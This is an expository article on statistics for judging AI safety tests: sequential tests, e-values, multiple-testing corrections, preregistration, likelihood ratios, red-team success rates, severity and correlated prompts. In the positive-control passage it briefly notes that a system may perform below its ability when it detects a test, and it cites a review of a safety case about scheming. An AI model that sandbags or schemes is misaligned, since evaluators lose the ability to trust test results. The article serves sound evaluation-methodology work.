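Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. The tester picks an unacceptable event rate and a good one, here 1% and 0.1%. After every trial, the tester updates the likelihood ratio of the good rate to the unacceptable one. After $c$ clean trials and $k$ failures, it is

$$M = \left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^{c} \left(\frac{0.001}{0.01}\right)^{k}.$$

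The ratio starts at 1. Each clean trial raises it by about 0.9%, and each failure divides it by ten. The tester clears the system when the ratio reaches 20, fails it when the ratio drops to 0.2, and otherwise runs another trial. A system with no failures reaches 20 after 332 trials. Each failure adds about 255 trials, so a system that fails once needs 587 in total. A failure in the first 77 trials ends the test at once.

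The threshold of 20 limits the chance of wrongly clearing a 1% system to 5%. Any sequence of results that ends in clearance is at least 20 times as probable at the 0.1% rate as at the 1% rate. The total probability of these sequences is at most 1 at the 0.1% rate, so it is at most 1/20 at the 1% rate. By the same reasoning, the lower threshold of 0.2 limits the chance of failing a 0.1% system to 20%.

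The closest fixed-size test runs 473 trials and allows one failure. To make the comparison fair, the table assumes that this test stops early if a second failure occurs.

| | True rate 0.1% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential test: chance of clearing | 89% | 4.4% |
| Sequential test: average trials | 365 | 149 |
| Fixed-size test: chance of clearing | 92% | 5.0% |
| Fixed-size test: average trials | 459 | 194 |

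Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a larger saving for their version of Wald's test, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees when the capability is absent. In the example above, a system that never produces the event always finishes in 332 trials, 30% fewer than 473. The simple test, which requires 299 trials without the event, would finish sooner still, so the sequential test saves trials only in comparison with a test that a system can pass even if the event occurs once.

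### Stopping for any reason

Wald's tester has to fix the stopping rule beforehand. In practice, the budget may run out, the launch date may move, or a manager may ask for another week of testing. Ramdas and colleagues survey newer methods that stay valid whatever the reason for stopping.

These methods treat a test as a bet. A bettor starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis that the event rate is 1%, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. An *e-value* is the outcome of such a bet: a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Wald's ratio qualifies. If the rate is 1%, the average factor by which a trial multiplies it is

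$$0.99 \times \frac{0.999}{0.99} + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1,$$

so the bettor can't expect to make money. Growing rich is then evidence against the hypothesis. *Ville's inequality*, from 1939, puts a number on it:

$$P(M \text{ ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

For a 5% error rate, the bettor must reach 20 dollars. The inequality covers the whole future of the game, so the lower threshold is optional, and the evaluator can check the results after every trial, stop when funding for testing runs out, and resume if more becomes available.

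The test of 299 clean trials is also a bet of this kind. The bettor stakes everything on each trial being clean, so the fortune grows by a factor of $1/0.99$ per trial and passes 20 dollars at trial 299. A single failure leaves the bettor with nothing. Ramdas and colleagues call this strategy "betting the farm" and warn against it. The tester who kept restarting went bankrupt about 19 times on average, and each time took a new dollar without counting the loss.

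Betting on a failure rate of 0.1% instead of zero takes 33 more clean trials, but the bettor still has money left after a failure. The upper bound is also slightly higher. For the chatbot with 520 harmless answers, this bet rules out every rate above 0.67%, compared with 0.57% for the fixed-size bound. A series of bounds that all hold at once, whenever testing stops, is called a *confidence sequence*.

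### What the bet needs in place of independence

The fixed-size bound needs independent trials with the same event rate. The bet needs less. Its null hypothesis is that the event rate, given everything seen so far, never falls below the rate the evaluator wants to exclude:

$$P(\text{event on the next trial} \mid \text{all results so far}) \ge 1\% \quad \text{at every trial}.$$

If that conditional rate is exactly 1%, the bet is fair, and if it is higher, the bettor loses money on average. The 5% guarantee therefore holds even if the rate varies above 1% or the evaluator chooses each prompt after reading the previous answers.

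*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint by three independent researchers, uses this property to certify groups of AI agents that work together. The test's false-certification rate was at most 4.71% for every permitted bet size. The researchers say the certificate requires no independence assumption at all, which is true of its error rate.

However, rejecting the null hypothesis only shows that the conditional rate fell below 1% at some point in the test. Suppose again that every trial rewords one request, which the system either always refuses or always grants. After one refusal the conditional rate is zero, so the ratio climbs to 20 and the test correctly rejects the null hypothesis, even if the system grants a tenth of all requests. To support a claim about new requests, the evaluator has to keep drawing new ones from the relevant pool.

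Stopping rules also assume that past trials are informative about the next one. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that if the event rate could change arbitrarily between trials, past results would give no information about the next trial, so no valid rule could determine when the rate had become low enough to stop.

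### AI evaluations that decide when to stop

Li and colleagues found that stopping does work for the probability that the next session will show a new kind of failure. This probability never rises during testing, because each new kind is added to the list of known ones. New kinds turn up often early in a test and would ruin a bettor who had staked everything at the start, so the method divides the dollar among bets that begin at different times, in shares fixed beforehand.

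The method was tested on SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents. A language model identified and described the failures, and grouping similar descriptions gave 538 kinds. In 97.3% of 1,000 simulated test campaigns, which drew sessions at random from the collection, the 95% bound stayed above the true probability throughout the first 3,000 sessions. Bringing the bound below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, each with a verified label. When a cheap automatic labeller did most of the scoring, with random checks to correct its errors, 896 verified labels were enough, but the test needed 8,943 sessions. Which approach is better depends on whether sessions or expert labels cost more. The method counts all kinds of failure alike, so a 10% bound does not show whether the failures it covers are minor or disastrous.

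Zhou and colleagues let the auditor choose which cases to test as well as when to stop. Their null hypothesis is that a system meets a minimum accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases. They audited a language-model pipeline that extracts facts such as housing problems and substance use from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With the required accuracy set at 83%, an auditor that used earlier results to focus on the weak categories detected the problem more often than most auditors with a fixed plan. An auditor given the weak categories in advance did better still. In another experiment, with science questions and an artificially added weakness, an auditor told where the weakness was could detect it in 15 to 25 observations.

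Passing such an audit is weaker evidence. To pass a system, the auditor has to reject a different hypothesis, that its own search will settle on a failing subgroup within a set budget. In the experiments, auditors with fixed plans often rejected that hypothesis for systems that had a weakness. Zhou and colleagues call these verdicts mathematically correct, since the systems passed those audits, but warn that readers may take them as proof of robustness.

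### Clearing many capabilities

Developers usually test for more than one danger. Suppose a model has 20 dangerous capabilities, each with a success rate of 1%, the lowest the developer considers unacceptable. If the developer tests each at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the probability of wrongly clearing at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error by the number of tests, giving 0.25% for each of the 20. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so the total stays within 5% whether or not the tests are independent. The number of clean trials rises from 299 to 597 per capability, because

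$$0.99^{597} \approx 0.25\%.$$

The sequential version needs a ratio of 400 instead of 20, which takes 663 clean trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on Simes's test, which can succeed when several results are moderately strong, even when none is strong enough to pass Bonferroni. By itself, though, Simes's test shows only that at least one capability is below its threshold, not which one.

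If the developer will release the model only when all 20 capabilities pass, the release decision needs no correction for multiple testing. If even one capability is unacceptable, the model can be released only if that capability is wrongly passed, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Adding more tests can only make a wrong release less likely.

A good model is then likely to fail at least one test. A model with a success rate of 0.1% on every capability passes one test of 299 clean trials 74% of the time, but passes all 20 independent tests only 0.25% of the time. A Bonferroni correction would make this worse. Running 773 trials per capability and allowing up to three successes in each test would help. Each test would still have a 5% error rate, and the model would have an 85% chance of passing all 20.

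A Bonferroni or similar correction is necessary when a single pass is enough to act on, as when a developer announces each cleared capability separately, or tests 20 versions of a model and releases any that passes. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) considers a similar choice among many rules for stopping a model's reasoning early to save computation. It tests all the rules on the same questions and limits the chance of certifying any unsafe one. The operator can then pick the certified rule that uses the least computation, and the limit still holds.

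### Tests that nobody reports

A correction for multiple testing works only if readers know how many tests were run. Suppose a developer runs five separate evaluations of 299 trials each on a system with a 1% event rate, perhaps with slightly different prompts or judges, and publishes one only if it records no events. The developer has a 22% chance of getting at least one such evaluation, and readers can't tell from the published result that the others were run.

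*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that researchers running AI experiments can choose from a vast number of combinations of prompts, models, sampling settings and methods of reading the output, and that trying one more costs almost nothing. Experiments on people are slow and expensive, which used to limit how many combinations researchers tried.

*Preregistration* means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. Under the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, researchers fix the model identifier, generation settings and exact prompts, disclose their pilot tests, and mark which analyses are exploratory. Kaur writes that drug regulators once treated small trials with no adverse events as evidence of safety, and that medicine came to require preregistered trials with adequate power after disasters such as thalidomide. *Reproducibility*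 (2025) found that AI publication venues did not require preregistration and argued that they should.

The plan for a sequential test can leave the number of trials open, but it has to fix the bet, the evidence threshold and the definition of the event. It should also require the evaluator to report every test started, including those abandoned after a failure.

Preregistration also makes disappointing results visible. Bhardwaj and colleagues preregistered an experiment of 18,000 missions to test whether two AI agents working in sequence fail together less often when they run on different models. Using different models did reduce the association between the agents' failures. They had also predicted a further reduction if the second model came from a different company, but they found none and reported that the prediction had failed.

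Publishing an analysis plan proves little if the researchers have already tried the analysis privately. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by registering a test of models that don't exist yet. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered the datasets, configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds on March 25, 2026. The main test used the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20, and five later models were used for exploratory follow-ups. The researchers could not have tried the test on Grok 4.20 before registering it, and release order determined which model they used.

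## How strongly does a result favour one hypothesis over another?

Suppose a regulator thinks the chatbot's rate of harmful answers is either 0.1% or 0.05%, with an even chance of each, and then learns that all 520 of its test answers were harmless. Both rates lie below the 95% upper bound of 0.57%, so the bound excludes neither. It also doesn't show which rate the result favours or by how much.

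To compare the rates, the regulator can use the likelihood ratio. A clean record has a probability of 59.4% at the worse rate, 0.1%, and 77.1% at the better rate, 0.05%, so the ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77.$$

The *odds* of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival. Multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. Here the odds of the worse rate fall from 1 to 0.77, so its probability falls from 50% to 43.5%. For a more suspicious regulator who started at 90%, it would fall to 87%. The two regulators still disagree about the chatbot, but they can agree that the evidence multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is a very small change.

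### Turing's unit of evidence

*A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979) describes how Alan Turing used likelihood ratios for codebreaking in 1940 or 1941. Turing took the logarithm of each ratio, called the *weight of evidence*, so that he could add independent pieces of evidence instead of multiplying them. He named the unit a *ban*, after the town of Banbury, where printers produced the codebreakers' scoring sheets. A *deciban* is a tenth of a ban, so a likelihood ratio of 10 is one ban, or 10 decibans.

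*Weight of Evidence*, a later survey by Good, gives the example of a die that may be loaded to land on six a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, which is 3 decibans of evidence. Any other number multiplies the odds by 4/5, which is about 1 deciban against loading. Good thinks one deciban is about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. The 520 harmless answers favour the lower rate by 1.1 decibans.

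Turing also calculated how much evidence a procedure would yield on average, before anyone carried it out. If the chatbot's true rate is 0.05%, a test of 520 prompts will yield on average only 0.35 decibans in favour of that rate over 0.1%. The average is this low because some tests will include a harmful answer, which favours 0.1%. An evaluator who did this calculation before running the test would know that it could hardly distinguish the two rates.

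The statistician Richard Royall treated the likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence that does not depend on anyone's prior beliefs. Under the *law of likelihood*, which *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) sets out and criticises, data support one hypothesis over another if and only if the data are more probable under the first. On many accounts, the ratio also measures how strong the support is. Royall generally applied the law to hypotheses that name a single value, such as a rate of exactly 0.1%. A claim that the rate is "below 0.1%" covers infinitely many values, each with its own likelihood. To get one ratio for that claim, an evaluator has to average the likelihoods using weights that amount to a prior.

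### When the ratio is a p-value

If the better rate is exactly zero, a clean record is certain under it, and the likelihood ratio becomes

$$\frac{(1-p)^n}{1} = (1-p)^n.$$

This is also the *p-value* of the test in the section on zero-event results, meaning the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the true rate is $p$. At the 95% upper bound of 0.57%, a clean record is therefore one-twentieth as probable as it would be if the chatbot never gave a harmful answer.

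A clean record favours an event rate of zero over 1% by 186 to 1, but few people would claim that a language model's rate is exactly zero. The evidence for any other rival to 1% is weaker, and the same record favours 0.5% over 1% by only 14 to 1. Good notes that a likelihood ratio is always less impressive than the p-value would suggest. For example, ten sixes in twenty throws favour the loaded die over a fair one by about 110 to 1, although a fair die would produce ten or more sixes only once in 1,670 sets of twenty throws.

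The table shows how the same 520 harmless answers affect even odds between other pairs of rates.

| Worse rate | Better rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the worse rate falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.95 | 48.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 43.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.63 | 38.5% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.59 | 37.3% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.073 | 6.8% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.007 | 0.7% |

A developer could make a result look strong or weak by choosing which two rates to compare, so anyone reporting a likelihood ratio has to name both. But choosing a better rate to compare with 0.1% can strengthen the result only so far, because the result still has a 37% probability under the 0.1% rate, even when the alternative is zero.

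### The evidential ceiling

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to calculate, before a test begins, how strong its evidence could be. The *evidential ceiling* of an evaluation with a fixed budget is the largest factor by which a single result could change the odds between elevated and acceptable risk. Evidence of safety and evidence of danger have separate ceilings. For a set of prompts, the evidence of safety is strongest when no answer is harmful, and the evidence of danger is strongest when every answer is harmful.

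Let $p$ be the worse rate and $rp$ the better one, where $r$ is a fraction. Kaur mostly uses $r = 0.5$, because developers' safety reports most often claim to have halved a rate. After $n$ clean trials the ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

An evaluator who wants the ratio to be no higher than some threshold $\tau$, such as 0.1 for a tenfold shift in the odds, can solve for the number of trials:

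$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p)/(1-rp)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p(1-r)}.$$

The next table gives Kaur's sample sizes, which a recalculation confirms. The last column, added here, gives the probability that a system with the better rate would complete the test without an event.

| Shift in the odds | Worse rate 1% | Worse rate 0.1% | Worse rate 0.01% | Worse rate 0.001% | Chance that the better system has no events |
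|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 | 50% |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 | 10% |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 | 1% |

If the budget allows at most $N$ trials, turning the formula round gives the lowest worse rate at which a clean result can still reach the threshold:

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}.$$

With 100,000 trials, $r = 0.5$ and a twofold shift, this boundary is about 0.0014%, or one event in 72,000 trials. If the worse rate is below this boundary, no clean result within the budget can halve the odds. Kaur concludes that for such dangers the field should stop asking for larger sets of prompts and rely on other kinds of evidence. Nobody has good estimates of the rates for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so we don't know whether any of them fall below the boundary.

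Kaur presents the boundary as two theorems, one of adequacy above it and one of impossibility below it. Both follow directly from the formula for $\Lambda_0$ once the threshold, the budget and the pair of rates are fixed. Kaur concedes that the mathematics is elementary, a special case of the 1983 result behind the rule of three, and claims novelty only for applying it to the design of evaluations. Kaur assumes a budget of 100,000 trials. A developer who could run ten million independent trials would have a boundary a hundred times lower. The choice of rates matters less here. For a twofold shift with 100,000 trials, the boundary is 0.0007% if the better rate is zero and 0.007% if it is nine-tenths of the worse one.

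The impossibility result is the more useful of the two. Above the boundary, a result with no events would be strong evidence, but even an acceptable system may be unlikely to produce one. A hundredfold shift in the odds between rates of 1% and 0.5% requires 915 trials without an event, and a system with a rate of 0.5% has only a 1% chance of that. Turing's average gives a more realistic sample size of about 3,000 trials, which is when the expected weight of evidence reaches 20 decibans (a hundredfold shift) if the true rate is 0.5%. A test of that length has to allow for some events.

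Kaur sees changing the scoring rule as the main way to move a danger across the boundary. A judge that also flags borderline answers counts more events, which raises the rates and makes a clean result more informative. But the result then supports a claim about borderline and harmful answers together, so it helps only if unsafe systems also give more borderline answers than safe ones. A search that adapts to the system's answers might need fewer trials than the formula suggests, and Kaur says this finding would overturn the boundary.

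### One failure against a clean result

If one of the 520 answers had been harmful, the likelihood ratio would have been

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n-1}.$$

For rates of 0.1% and 0.05% it is 1.54, or 1.9 decibans in favour of the worse rate. The clean result was worth 1.1 decibans in favour of the better one, so a single failure would have told the evaluator more. The two results carry equal weight when the worse rate is at what Kaur calls the crossing rate:

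$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}.$$

For 520 trials and $r = 0.5$, the crossing rate is 0.13%. Kaur writes that above this rate the clean result is the stronger evidence, and that at a worse rate of 1% it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer. The arithmetic is correct, but at 1% both results favour the better rate. A system with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers in 520 trials, and a system with half that rate would give two or three, so a single harmful answer is also evidence for the better rate. The figure of 1.4 therefore shows only that finding no harmful answers is stronger evidence of safety than finding one.

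As Kaur notes, a single failure switches from favouring the worse rate to favouring the better one when the worse rate passes 0.27%, twice the crossing rate. The worse rate must therefore lie between 0.13% and 0.27% for a clean result to outweigh a failure that points towards danger. The crossing rate also depends on how the two rates compare. It rises to 0.25% if the better rate is a tenth of the worse one. If the better rate is zero, there is no crossing, because a single harmful answer refutes the better hypothesis.

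A failure that evaluators can reproduce is also evidence that the system can produce the harmful output at all. If the procedure would wrongly report such a failure 1% of the time when the system lacks the ability, a report multiplies the odds that the system has it by about 100. Kaur warns against comparing that 100 with the 0.77 from the clean test, because the 100 compares "can" with "cannot" while the 0.77 compares two rates.

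### Why attack success is not evidence

Red teams, the people who try to provoke harmful behaviour, often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that worked. A high rate suggests a skilled team. If that team fails against another system, how strongly the failure suggests that the system is safe depends on how often the team also succeeds against safe systems.

Let $q_1$ be the probability that a procedure produces the harmful behaviour in an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so in an acceptable one. After $n$ independent attempts, all of which fail, the likelihood ratio is

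$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

Kaur compares two invented red-team campaigns. Both succeed against 90% of unsafe systems, but one succeeds against 10% of acceptable systems and the other against 85%. If the first campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. If the second fails, they fall by a factor of 1.5. Five failures of the second campaign would lower the odds by a factor of $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, which is still less than one failure of the first. If unsafe systems answered 0.1% of prompts harmfully and acceptable systems 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 harmless answers to match one failure of the first campaign. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds of system, its failure doesn't change the odds.

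Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more broadly that attack success rates often fail to support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack works better, because studies compare unlike quantities or measure them poorly. Under Kaur's formula, even a valid success rate against unsafe systems is only half of what an evaluator needs.

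To estimate $q_1$, an evaluator needs a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur states that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. Without that figure, a red team's failure could mean that the system is safe or that the team was not good enough.

The control result has sampling error. Suppose a red team succeeds in 18 of 20 campaigns against a model with the capability. The estimate of $q_1$ is 90%, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of 72%. If $q_0$ is 10%, a failed campaign against a new system reduces the odds that it has the capability by a factor of 9 at the estimate, but only 3.2 at the lower bound. A positive control can also mislead if it is easier to attack than the new system, or if the new system performs below its ability when it detects a test.

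Estimating $q_0$ is harder, because it requires a system that everyone accepts as safe. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on $q_0$ if no estimate is available. Using the bound understates the evidence from a failed campaign, which is cautious when arguing that a system is safe.

The attempts counted by $n$ also have to be the same unit that the probabilities describe. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, and $q_1$ is the success probability of the whole campaign, then $n$ is 1. Treating the prompts as a hundred independent attempts would raise the ratio to the hundredth power and make the evidence seem far stronger than it is.

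### How much evidence is enough?

A threshold for the likelihood ratio can come from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $L$ be the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Deployment has the lower expected cost when

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \times L \le P(\text{acceptable}) \times 1,$$

which means that the odds of an unsafe system must be no higher than $1/L$. These are the odds after the test, so they equal the prior odds $O_0$ multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The ratio therefore has to satisfy

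$$\Lambda_0 \le \tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

In Kaur's example, a regulator thinks an unsafe deployment would be a hundred times as bad as a delay, and starts from even odds. The threshold is then 0.01. Reaching it takes 915 clean trials if the rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, and 9,204 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. The chatbot's ratio of 0.77 would justify deployment from even odds only if an unsafe deployment were no more than 1.3 times as bad as a delay.

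The prior odds have as much influence as the costs. If the regulator had started with odds of 1 to 100 that the system was unsafe, the threshold would be 1, and the regulator could approve the system without a test. A developer who is confident in a product can therefore use this rule to justify not testing it. In its discussion of a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) considers likelihood ratios but leaves point estimates out of its main text because they would be highly subjective.

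The rule also assumes a sharp line between the two hypotheses. Over a million prompts like those in the test, a system with a rate of 0.1% would give about 1,000 harmful answers and one with a rate of 0.05% about 500. It is hard to see how the first could be a hundred times as bad as a delay while the second is acceptable. A ratio that large makes more sense when the rates are far apart, and fewer clean trials are then needed. From even odds and with the same ratio, ruling out 0.1% in favour of 0.01% takes 5,115 clean trials, compared with 9,204 in favour of 0.05%.

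### Would the test have found the problem?

A likelihood ratio only compares hypotheses, so the one it favours may not be well supported. When a test records no events, the best-supported event rate is exactly zero. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no events in 59% of tests with 520 prompts, and in each of those tests the law of likelihood would favour a rate of zero over the true rate.

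The philosopher Deborah Mayo, whose blog carried the attack on the law of likelihood, and the econometrician Aris Spanos propose a different standard in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (2006). They argue that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe test*. This means that the data agree with the claim and that the test would very probably have produced a less favourable result if the claim were false. They compare this with a difficult exam, where a high mark is good evidence that a student knows the material if a student who didn't know it would almost never score so well.

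For the claim that the chatbot's event rate is at most $p$, any harmful answer would have been a less favourable result. The severity of the clean test is therefore the probability of at least one event at that rate:

$$\text{severity} = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the rate of harmful answers were 0.1%, 520 trials would have only a 41% chance of producing one, so the test is poor evidence that the rate is at most 0.1%. Mayo and Spanos call such an inference a fallacy of acceptance. In their example, a researcher tests whether an average is above 12, gets a statistically insignificant sample average of 12.3, and infers that the true average is at most 12.1. If the true average were 12.1, she would get a result no higher than hers 84% of the time, so the severity of her test for that inference is only 16%.

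The next table compares the three approaches on the 520 harmless answers. The likelihood column compares each rate with half that rate.

| Claim | Likelihood ratio in favour of half the rate | Does the 95% bound support the claim? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 14 to 1 | Yes | 99.5% |
| At most 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 | No | 92.6% |
| At most 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 | No | 41% |
| At most 0.05% | 1.1 to 1 | No | 23% |

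For a clean test, severity adds no information to the confidence bound. It reaches 95% at 0.57%, which is also the 95% bound, and 99% at the 99% bound. Severity changes only how the result is reported. Mayo and Spanos object that a confidence interval treats all the values inside it alike, whereas severity gives each claim its own figure.

Severity also depends on the number of events observed, while power does not. In the 628-trial test that allows up to two events, the power is the same whether a system has two events or none. The severity of the claim that the rate is at most 1% is about 95% after two events and 99.8% after none.

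Severity and likelihood can give quite different impressions of the same result. The 520 answers favour a rate of 0.05% over 1% by 143 to 1, but the severity of the claim that the rate is at most 0.05% is only 23%. The test probed the 1% rate well, so the large ratio is evidence against 1%, but it is not evidence that 0.05% is correct. *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing* (2022), another post on Mayo's blog, argues more generally that severe testing considers alternative hypotheses but is not a comparative account of evidence.

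Another difference is that severity depends on the stopping rule and the likelihood ratio does not. Suppose two evaluators each record two failures in 628 trials. One planned 628 trials from the start. The other planned 299, then extended the test to 473 after one failure and to 628 after a second. For both, the likelihood ratio favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by 5.9 to 1. The severity of the claim that the rate is below 1% is about 95% for the first evaluator but 91% for the second, because the extensions gave a system with a 1% rate more chances to pass.

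A regulator who must limit how often unsafe systems pass needs to account for those extra chances. The regulator could still use a likelihood ratio by fixing both rates beforehand and requiring a ratio of 20, as in Wald's sequential test. A ratio of 5.9 is much too low, so neither evaluator could clear the system.

A severity requirement needs a threshold too, and the right one depends on the amount of data. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that severity does not converge as the sample grows unless the threshold changes with the sample size. With a fixed 95% threshold, for example, a system with a rate of exactly 1% will pass as "below 1%" in about one test in twenty, whether the test has ten thousand trials or a million. Raising the threshold towards 100% at a suitable pace as trials accumulate removes this error in the long run, but a stricter threshold makes it harder for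 a good system to pass at any given sample size.

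## What changes when the trials are not independent?

Nearly every figure so far for the chatbot's 520 harmless answers comes from multiplying one probability by itself 520 times. This multiplication is correct only if the answers are independent. People who build benchmarks often write a modest number of requests and then reword them. Suppose the 520 prompts are 52 requests, each worded in ten ways. An evaluator who has seen the chatbot refuse nine wordings of a request for a phishing email learns little from the tenth refusal.

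### Where dependence comes from

Trials depend on each other when they share something that affects the outcome. The table lists the common cases and, for each one, the unit an evaluator can usually treat as independent.

| What the trials share | Example | Independent unit |
|---|---|---|
| A template | Ten wordings of one request | The family of prompts |
| A prompt | Five answers to the same prompt | The prompt |
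| An agent's run | A hundred steps towards one goal | The whole run |
| A red-team campaign | A hundred prompts, each based on the last answer | The whole campaign |
| A judge | One model scores every answer | The judge, so there is only one |

An agent that misreads its task at the third step carries the mistake into later steps, so the steps are not independent and a run of 100 steps counts as one trial. To get a second trial from a red-team campaign, Kaur suggests that the team start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

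The right unit also depends on the claim. If a claim covers only one fixed prompt, separately generated answers to that prompt are independent trials. If it covers harmful requests in general, those answers are dependent because they share a prompt, and the evaluator has sampled only one request. Differences between prompts don't create dependence by themselves. An evaluator who draws 520 prompts separately from a large pool and collects one answer to each has 520 independent trials, even if some prompts are far more dangerous than others.

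### The design effect

Suppose each trial's score has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two trials in the same family have correlation $\rho$, known as the *intraclass correlation*. It is 0 if one outcome gives no information about another in the family, and 1 if the whole family always agrees. The sum of $m$ scores then has $m$ variance terms and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms, so the variance of their average is

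$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

Without correlation it would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, and dividing the number of trials by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would estimate the average equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For 52 families of ten prompts with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 520 trials are worth about 274. With a correlation of 1 they are worth 52, one for each family. The upper bound after a clean test then rises from 0.57% to

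$$1-0.05^{1/52} \approx 5.6\%.$$

Adding more wordings helps less and less, because a family, however large, is never worth more than $1/\rho$ independent trials. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a preprint on people's preferences between AI answers, inverts the formula to find how many trials from a single cluster match a given number of independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, it takes 99 trials to match 50 independent ones and 891 to match 90, and no number of trials can match 100.

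### How strong the correlation is in practice

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent answers. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which measures how far Google's Gemini models flatter or defer to users, the original tests treated 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent. The preprint itself reports this error. The correlation within prompts was 0.171, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. Every main effect kept its direction in an analysis that accounted for the clustering.

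Results on questions generated from a common source can be highly correlated. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, contains an average of about 45 questions generated from each rule. Across 30 models, the correlation within rules ranged from 0.87 to 0.91, which reduced the effective sample size to about 130. Accounting for this correlation increases the margin of error for a model that scores 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

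Broad subject areas create weaker dependence. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models in the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in 14 subjects. The score differences between two models on questions in the same subject had a median correlation of only 0.001. The median design effect was still 1.88 because each subject contains about 859 questions. In one of the nine comparisons, the design effect was 31.5 because the gap between the two models came mostly from particular subjects.

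In these studies, the researchers knew which trials belonged together. If a benchmark's documentation doesn't identify the families, evaluators can infer them. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by their embeddings, numerical representations of their meaning, and treats the number of groups as unknown. It found dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks.

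### From an effective sample size to a bound

Putting 274 into the exact binomial formula gives an upper bound of 1.09%, but this is only a heuristic. The design effect describes how correlation changes the variance of an average, whereas the bound for a clean test depends on the probability of seeing zero events, which correlation changes by a different amount.

A *beta-binomial model* calculates the probability of zero events directly. Each family has its own event rate, which comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Within a family, trials are independent at that rate. If the average rate is $p$ and $s=(1-\rho)/\rho$, the probability that all $m$ trials in a family are harmless is

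$$\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{(1-p)s+i}{s+i}.$$

Raising this to the power 52 gives the probability that the chatbot passes the whole test, and setting that probability to 5% gives the bound. For a correlation of 0.1, the bound is 0.82%, so a clean family counts as about seven independent trials, compared with 5.3 under the heuristic.

| Correlation within families | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
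|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 274 | 1.09% | 0.82% |
| 0.25 | 160 | 1.85% | 1.19% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.12% | 1.96% |
| 1 | 52 | 5.60% | 5.60% |

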